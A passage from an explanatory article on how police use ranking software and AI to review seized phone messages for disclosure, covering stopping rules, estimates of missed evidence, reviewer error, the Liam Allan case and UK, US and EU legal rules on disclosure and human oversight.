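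This works only if a message that one search misses is no harder for the other to find. Both will tend to find open threats and miss messages that use private nicknames. If that raised the overlap from 49 to 57, the estimate would fall to 171, and the force would think it had missed nine relevant messages when it had missed 38. Two products trained on similar data could agree almost perfectly and still miss the same evidence. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) cites work that uses a related technique, Chao's estimator, to decide when to stop reviewing documents.

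Such stopping rules are a large part of the research on technology-assisted review. Some systems re-rank the remaining documents as reviewers make decisions, and reviewers can track how often relevant ones appear. If the last 500 messages contained only one, the next 500, or about 40 minutes of reading, will probably contain about one more. This is a sensible way to decide whether to continue, but it assumes that the remaining relevant messages resemble those already found. If reviewers have mostly marked threats as relevant, the software may have ranked messages that support an alibi near the end.

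According to *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), under most rules reviewers stop once they have found a chosen share of all the relevant documents. The paper instead tests rules that end the review when there is enough evidence to answer the question at hand, in this case whether a medical test is accurate enough. These rules gave comparable results and required examining substantially fewer documents. In a criminal case, this approach would be risky if "enough" meant enough to charge someone, because an officer could reach that point before opening the message that explains the rest.

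Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a more cautious rule, which chooses between cut-offs set in advance. A force might consider reading the top 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 messages and decide how many misses it could accept. It would first sample the messages ranked below the top 20,000. If that sample met the target, it would test the 10,000 cut-off, then the 5,000 one, stopping at the first failure and using the last cut-off that passed. Reading fewer messages can't reduce the number of misses, so the force can test several cut-offs in this order without raising its overall risk of a false all-clear above 5%. If the 20,000 cut-off fails, the force has to read further or improve the software.

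For routine cases, a force that can't spend 20 hours checking each one could spread the sample over many similar phones. Reading 150 unread messages from each of 95 phones would take about 12 minutes per phone and give a total sample of 14,250. The force could then estimate roughly how many relevant messages its software misses on an average phone. It would learn very little about any particular phone, and the average could be good even if the software had missed many messages in Albanian on one of them.

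### When the sample's own reviewers miss things

Everything above assumes that people recognise a relevant item when they see one, but evidence from legal review casts doubt on this. An inattentive reviewer would report that a sample contained no relevant items even if it did.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. The first-pass reviewers, junior contract lawyers, had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant.

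One of the software tools had placed 97% of the relevant documents in front of the reviewers, but only 64% were left after the reviewers made their decisions. That is almost exactly the product of the software's recall and the reviewers' sensitivity (97% × 66%). Anyone who saw only the final figure might have blamed the software. Even with 73 relevant documents, the 95% interval for that figure ran from 52% to 75%.

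The expert may not always have been right. The expert also rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had accepted, so they had different ideas of what was relevant. Cormack and Grossman point out that even one expert who judges the same documents twice will disagree with some of their own earlier decisions. Police officers investigating an assault may have a clearer idea of what they are looking for than lawyers in a dispute over opioids, but the messages they read can be ambiguous too.

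If the force knows the lowest sensitivity its reviewers are likely to have, it can correct for their misses:

most messages that could be missing = figure from the sample ÷ reviewer sensitivity

For the clean sample of 1,000, the figure was 285. It rises to about 317 if reviewers recognise 90% of relevant messages and to 432 if they recognise 66%. This adjustment requires that the reviewers' mistakes are independent and that the recognition rate holds for the kinds of messages in the sample. The second condition is hard to meet because the test messages used to measure that rate may be easier to recognise than the messages the software ranked low.

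Relevant messages are rare below the cut-off, so an officer who knows that a sample came from there may read it less carefully and miss more of them. The force could mix the sample with messages from above the cut-off without telling the officer which are which. This would take longer, but it would also give the force a second opinion on messages that the first reviewers had marked irrelevant.

Kent's test had the same weakness, because it counted a closed case as solvable only if investigators solved it. If they failed to identify an attacker whom better detectives would have found, the test counted the tool as correct.

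### Do police forces publish these checks?

The clearest example is Kent's test, which McFadzien and Sherman call the first published study to check a tool by investigating a random sample of cases that police would otherwise not have investigated. They recommend repeating such tests to check that the tool stays accurate.

The Cambridge Centre has built similar tools for Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset. Its description of them includes no error rates or mention of random tests. For British Transport Police, Sharp developed a model that would cut the share of pickpocketing cases selected for investigation from 90.6% to 29.8% and save an estimated £2.5 million over five years. Sharp proposed a randomised trial to test the model in practice, which would be well worth doing before anyone relies on the estimated savings.

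Many police forces already check samples of cases for other reasons. HMICFRS reported in 2023 that Kent Police required inspectors to check 15 crimes a month. Such checks can reveal careless work or badly recorded decisions, but they are unlikely to reveal what the triage tool misses, because a reviewer can't tell from a closed file whether a proper investigation would have solved the case. The samples are also too small. If 0.7% of closed cases are solvable, a sample of 15 has a 90% chance of containing none.

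## What does the law require a person to examine?

None of the main rules in England and Wales, the United States or the European Union requires a person to read every item that police hold. A diligent reviewer who reads only the top of a ranked queue could comply with most of these rules and still never open a message that would clear the suspect.

### Material that helps the accused

Parliament passed the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act in 1996, after failures of disclosure in England and Wales had contributed to several miscarriages of justice. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) describes how the Act and its code of practice divide the work:

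| Person | Duty |
|---|---|
| Investigator | Pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect, and keep relevant material |
| Disclosure officer | Examine that material, list whatever the prosecution doesn't plan to use, and point out items that might help the defence |
| Prosecutor | Give the defence anything that meets the disclosure test, and keep the question under review |
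| Defence | Say what is in dispute, usually in a defence statement |

Material meets the disclosure test if it might reasonably be considered capable of weakening the prosecution's case or helping the defence. The government plans to make clear in guidance that this test is objective, so an officer's sincere belief that a message was useless wouldn't decide whether it met the test. In the pub case, the message "Still stuck on the train" clearly meets it, because it suggests the suspect was somewhere else.

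But material counts as relevant if it appears to an investigator or disclosure officer to have some bearing on the case, so someone has to notice the message first. The code also lets investigators decide which material on a computer it is reasonable to examine, and how. If the suspect has said nothing about a train, a reviewer who reads only the top five messages has probably done what the law requires. Once the suspect tells police where he was, checking his messages from that evening becomes a reasonable line of inquiry.

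The duty to keep disclosure under review helps because software will often rank a phone's messages before anyone knows what the defence will be. A force that has ranked them to find threats should search them again when the defence statement arrives.

A tool can look accurate overall while doing badly on material that helps the accused. If 190 of the 200 relevant messages on a phone are incriminating and 10 help the accused, a tool could miss all 10 and still find 95% of the relevant messages.

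| Type of message | On the phone | Above the cut-off | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 190 | 177 | 93% |
| Helps the suspect | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All relevant messages | 200 | 180 | 90% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 90% recall for this tool, although it misses seven of the ten messages the defence most needs. Developers who tune a tool on threats and drug deals may never notice this, because their test data may contain few alibis. A useful accuracy measure would include a separate recall figure for material that points away from the suspect.

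### The Liam Allan case

Police officers have missed such messages in cases that did not involve ranking software. Liam Allan, a 22-year-old criminology student, spent almost two years on bail before his trial for rape and sexual assault at Croydon Crown Court in December 2017. Police had a download of about 40,000 messages from the complainant's phone but had not given it to the defence. Jerry Hayes, a barrister who had just taken over the prosecution, had the messages given to the defence. Allan's barrister, Julia Smart, worked through them overnight and found some that contradicted the complainant's account, and the prosecution dropped the case.

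A joint review by the Metropolitan Police and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), published in January 2018, found that nobody had deliberately withheld the messages. It attributed the failure to error, a lack of challenge and a lack of knowledge. A wider review of live rape and serious sexual assault prosecutions then found disclosure problems in 47 cases.

At five seconds per message, reading all 40,000 would take about 56 hours. Smart had one night, so she presumably searched for particular conversations, and she knew from her client what they might contain. More time might have helped the officer, but a search by someone who knew the defence case worked within hours.

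Software that collected every message mentioning Allan might have brought the decisive ones to the officer's attention, so the case isn't an argument against all software. But if the tool had ranked messages by how strongly they supported an allegation of rape, it would probably have put the decisive ones near the bottom.

### What the 2026 reforms would allow

Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister who specialises in financial crime, reviewed the disclosure rules for the government and made 45 recommendations in March 2025. In its July 2026 response, the government agreed that software may assist at each stage of disclosure and that there is no general duty to review every item by hand.

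| Task | What software could do | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant material | Identify items that may matter to the case | Will amend the code |
| Finding material that may help the defence | Pick out items for the disclosure officer to show the prosecutor | Will amend the code |
| Applying the disclosure test | Help the prosecutor review a large volume of those items | Will amend the code |
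| Listing unused material | Draft a description of each item | Will run pilots first |
| Listing very large collections | Build the list from metadata, such as dates and senders | Will amend the code |

The disclosure officer and the prosecutor keep their legal duties when they use the technology. The Home Office calls it an aid to "thinking" disclosure and says it can't replace professional judgement. A disclosure officer who relied on a poor tool would therefore still be responsible for the result, at least formally.

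Using software at several stages in a row can lose more helpful items than the accuracy of any single stage would suggest. If software passed on 90% of the helpful items at each of the first three stages, and nobody looked at the rest, only 73% would reach the end.

The government has not said how accurate the software must be. Fisher recommended a working group on issues including how to measure accuracy, security and value for money. The government will instead set up a forum with two groups, after mapping the bodies that already exist. One group, which will include defence lawyers and judges, will discuss how the tools are used and whether trials remain fair. The other is for law enforcement and similar bodies, and its remit includes how to assess the tools' performance. The defence may therefore be absent when officials decide whether to measure recall.

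A separate protocol will cover human oversight, testing, record-keeping and checks for bias. It will build on a procedure that police chiefs and the CPS have developed for using AI in investigations. Fisher also wanted better data on how disclosure works, such as how long officers spend on it and why courts adjourn cases. His list of suggested data doesn't include how often police miss relevant material.

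Most of these changes don't need a new Act. In its full response, the government promises to update the code, which a minister can do by an order laid before Parliament, although the Home Office announcement referred to "legislating" to allow the use of AI. Requiring the prosecution to tell the defence about its software may mean changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which an independent committee writes. Fisher's idea of letting police send unredacted files to the CPS for charging decisions would have required much bigger changes, including to data protection and human rights law. The government is looking for practical ways to reduce redaction instead.

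Keir Starmer's government made these promises, and Britain has since changed prime minister. Some also depended on the government's decisions about a wider review of the criminal courts by Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge. The government responded to the review in October 2026, when the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) announced plans to trial virtual remand hearings. Officers work under the old disclosure code until a revised one takes effect.

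### The case for reading only part of the material

Fisher's strongest argument is about the volume of material. The largest case on the Serious Fraud Office's system has 48 million documents, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office proposes AI tooling to accelerate digital disclosure*. Fisher called it "inconceivable" that officers could accurately review and list all the unused material by hand. At 30 seconds per document, reading everything once would take 400,000 hours, or about a year's work for 267 people. A suspect would wait years for a trial, and tired reviewers would still miss things.

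The government also cites an estimate that officers spent 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that the CPS then decided to take no further. This is a weaker argument for AI, because asking a prosecutor earlier whether the case was worth pursuing might have saved those hours without changing how officers read documents.

Even before Fisher's review, the law allowed investigators to leave some material unread. In *R v R*, a 2015 case about a huge quantity of seized computer files, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors did not have to do the impossible and could use search terms and sampling. It said the law sets the required result of disclosure but is flexible about the method. In *Bater-James* (2020), the court added that police need a good reason to go through a witness's phone at all, so a duty to read everything would also conflict with privacy law.

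However, a reasonable method doesn't guarantee a safe conviction. If the message from the train surfaced five years later, the Court of Appeal could quash the conviction even though the reviewer had broken no rule. The government accepts that prosecutors should then ask why disclosure failed and whether the same failing affected other cases. If software caused the failure, they should expect other cases to be affected, because the same tool will have ranked similar messages low on other phones.

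### What defence lawyers object to

The law firm Peters & Peters uses disclosure software itself and, in its analysis of the reforms, *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), welcomes a single framework. Its main worry is that the government is approving, for the first time, a process in which software can identify material for relevance and disclosure without any human review. Given the 2015 judgment, "for the first time" may overstate how much the law is changing, but a language model is much harder for a defence lawyer to question than a set of search terms.

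A lawyer can challenge a list of search terms by reading it and asking why "train" is missing, but to challenge a model's ranking, the lawyer may need to know what the developers trained it on, how officers prompted it and where its cut-off was. Peters & Peters points out that small firms and legal aid clients may not be able to pay for this. The firm also notes that a seat in the new forum gives the defence no technical expertise, and suggests several sources of independent scrutiny, including a regulator or a jointly appointed expert. Appointing a joint expert in every case would be expensive, but it would cost much less if the expert only checked a random sample of what the software had left out.

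Fisher wanted an officer to certify in each Crown Court case that the software had been set up and used properly. The government accepts in principle that prosecutors should describe the technology but prefers to rely on each organisation's general checks. Peters & Peters sees this as a loss of transparency, which is a reasonable concern because general checks can miss a failure in a particular case. But a certificate gives little assurance if the person signing it doesn't understand the tool, and the forensic managers whom Wilson-Kovacs and Wilcox interviewed didn't understand even the Case Prioritization Matrix.

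Leveson's proposal to let the defence suggest search terms for unused material and see the results would probably do more to find missed messages. In the pub case, the defence would suggest "train" and find message 8. The government accepts the principle but hasn't settled how it would work. It has also promised to explore a pilot of Fisher's special regime, which would cover only the most complex cases and so exclude an assault outside a pub. Under that regime, prosecutors would give the court full details of how they had configured their software, and a judge would oversee what the defence could learn about the software or whether the defence could use it.

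Lists built from metadata could help too. If a list showed that the suspect sent a message at the time of the attack, his lawyer could ask to see the message even if no officer had read it. However, the disclosure schedules cover only relevant material, and if police list the whole phone download as one item, the defence learns that the messages exist but not which ones matter.

Fisher also suggested a scheme that would have bypassed the ranking. In a case with one defendant, the prosecution could have returned the defendant's own material and would then not have had to search it for helpful items. A defendant who remembers texting from a train can find the message on a copy of his phone in minutes. The government rejected the idea, partly because police are supposed to extract only what they need and already have backlogs. The objection to full extraction is reasonable, but it is weaker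 when police have already copied the messages. The scheme also wouldn't have helped Allan, because the messages he needed were on somebody else's phone.

*New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing*, from the law reform charity JUSTICE, calls for a body that could set basic technical rules for police AI across England and Wales. Chief officers have led most police AI work so far and paid for it from their own core budgets, according to the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Whether the police use a well-tested tool in a defendant's case may therefore depend on where they arrested him.

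### The pause on AI in court papers

While the government was preparing to expand the use of AI in disclosure, Alex Murray, head of the national centre PoliceAI, intervened to stop some forces from using commercial AI tools for criminal justice work that had not been properly assessed. The Financial Times reported his intervention in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. In late August, Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported that forces had been told to pause some uses, including preparing court statements.

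The pause seems to apply more to writing documents than to sorting evidence. The compliance training company VinciWorks says forces had used the tools to turn interviews into court statements and to prepare documents related to disclosure. IBTimes UK says the instruction also affects "evidence-handling processes", but reports that Murray still sees potential in AI for processing large volumes of digital evidence. Police can therefore probably still use AI to rank the messages on a phone, but may no longer be allowed to draft the disclosure papers about them with a commercial chatbot.

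There is no public sign that Murray has lifted the pause, but it was never a ban on generative AI. On the day of Police Professional's report, the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced a course for officers on using Microsoft Copilot.

Police Professional reports that a Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork meant to influence charging decisions, and that several rape convictions are under review. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes another case, *R v Gibson*, which the court dealt with in September. An officer had given Copilot a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The court called this "deplorable" and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement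 in this way, a ruling that will still apply after any pause ends.

The sentencing judge in *Gibson* recognised the statement as advocacy and relied only on facts that the victim had given in her interview. Murray says that forces tell officers in their policies to check everything Copilot produces. This advice is sensible for a statement, which an officer can compare with the interview, but it does not help with a message that the officer never opens.

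### Brady v. Maryland

American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence favourable to the defendant. John Brady admitted taking part in a fatal robbery but said his companion had done the killing. Prosecutors withheld a statement in which the companion confessed to the killing. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that withholding such evidence violates due process if it is material to guilt or punishment, whether or not the prosecutor acted in bad faith.

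The duty to disclose covers favourable evidence that is material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result (*United States v. Bagley*, 1985). Prosecutors must also find out about favourable evidence known to the police (*Kyles v. Whitley*, 1995).

*Brady* is narrower than the English rule in one respect. English investigators must follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect, whereas *Brady* mainly governs what the prosecution does with evidence it has. If nobody has opened a message on a seized phone, it is unclear whether police "know" about it. A reviewer who read only the top of the queue could therefore comply with *Brady* more easily than with the English code.

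American prosecutors can avoid part of the problem by handing over the whole collection. In the case of Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, the government gave the defence several hundred million pages in searchable form. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that the government generally didn't have to identify the pages that helped the defence, though deliberately burying them might break the disclosure rule. Handing over everything means the defendant doesn't have to rely on the prosecution's ranking, but he must pay for his own, which Skilling could do far more easily than most people.

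The duty can also cover the software. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defendant details of the facial recognition search that had led police to him, because he might use them to challenge the identification. Defence lawyers could ask for the rest of a candidate list on the same grounds.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Disclosure law is about the evidence. The EU's AI Act also has rules about the person who oversees the software. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

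- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

Few laws mention automation bias by name. One that does requires the provider only to make it possible for reviewers to remain aware of the bias, and nobody has to show that reviewers avoid it.

The list of high-risk police uses includes tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess in certain ways the risk that someone will offend, or profile people during an investigation. VioGén seems a clear example of the first kind, although lawyers could argue over whether a fixed scoring form counts as AI. Remote biometric identification, which includes many police face searches, is listed separately.

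The Act may not cover a ranked queue of messages. Sorting messages by relevance is different from judging whether evidence is reliable, and the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. Its recitals give indexing, searching and text processing as examples. The exemption doesn't apply to tools that profile people, so the Act would probably cover software that looks for signs of a narcissistic personality but might not cover a tool that looks for threats. The threat-detection tool could still do just as much harm if it ranked a message containing an alibi too low for a reviewer to see it.

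These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The rules do not bind British police forces.

Even where Article 14 applies, reading only the top of the queue would probably satisfy it. A reviewer who does this can still know about automation bias, understand the scores, open any message and override every score she sees. The best argument against this is that nobody can understand a system's limits without knowing roughly what it misses. Another article requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but it doesn't specify recall, so a provider could choose a more flattering measure.

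The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. Verification can catch mistaken matches, but the rule applies only after the system has identified somebody, so the two people would not see an offender ranked 51st if the list stops at 50.

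### Proving automation bias in a single case

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how anyone could enforce a duty of awareness. They argue that the Act puts too much responsibility on software providers, although automation bias also depends on where and how people use the software. For example, a police force decides how many messages a reviewer must read per hour, and an on-screen warning can't make up for an impossible target. They want technical standards to reflect current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and users accountable.

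Proving that automation bias caused a particular mistake is even harder. Suppose a face examiner wrongly accepts a match that the software has labelled "same person". People make that mistake without software too. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of non-matching pairs with no label and 25% of those labelled "same person". If the label never prevented a mistake, the share of these mistakes that it caused was:

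(25 − 19) ÷ 25 = 24%

So even though the label clearly influenced the group, any given mistake probably had another cause. With only this evidence, a court that asked whether automation bias more likely than not caused a particular mistake would always have to answer no. Better evidence about an individual, such as an answer recorded before the label appeared, could change that.

A missed message is hard to explain, because a log of opened messages doesn't record why the reviewer stopped reading. Regulators would do better to look for patterns across many cases, for example by checking whether reviewers miss known test items more often when the software gives those items low scores.

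### Decisions made solely by software

European and British data protection laws also limit decisions that software makes alone. Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on people or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include the right to have a person intervene.

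General laws such as the Data Protection Act 2018 may limit what police in Britain do with AI, according to the AI Justice Atlas' *United Kingdom*. Under a 2025 amendment to that Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging whether there is must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Police may generally make significant decisions that are solely automated if they tell the person affected and allow a challenge and human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as biometric data used to identify someone. Police can skip some safeguards to protect an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision.

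Under the similar rule for companies, European data protection authorities say that meaningful involvement requires more than rubber-stamping. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Of these rules, this one comes closest to covering a diligent reviewer who reads only the top of the queue. Even if she has the authority and uses her own judgment, she hasn't considered all the relevant data if the alibi is in message 8 and she didn't read it.

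The rule will still rarely help a suspect in this position, because leaving a message unread isn't usually a decision about anyone in the legal sense. The decision to charge is what harms the suspect, and a prosecutor makes it after reading a file. The prosecutor's involvement is meaningful, even though the file is missing the one message that matters.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned the rule for companies, so it doesn't directly bind the police. If courts applied the same reasoning to the police, a VioGén rating might count as an automated decision, because officers keep the rating about 95% of the time. A score that hides a message would be harder to challenge this way, because the person it harms would first have to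 learn that the message exists.
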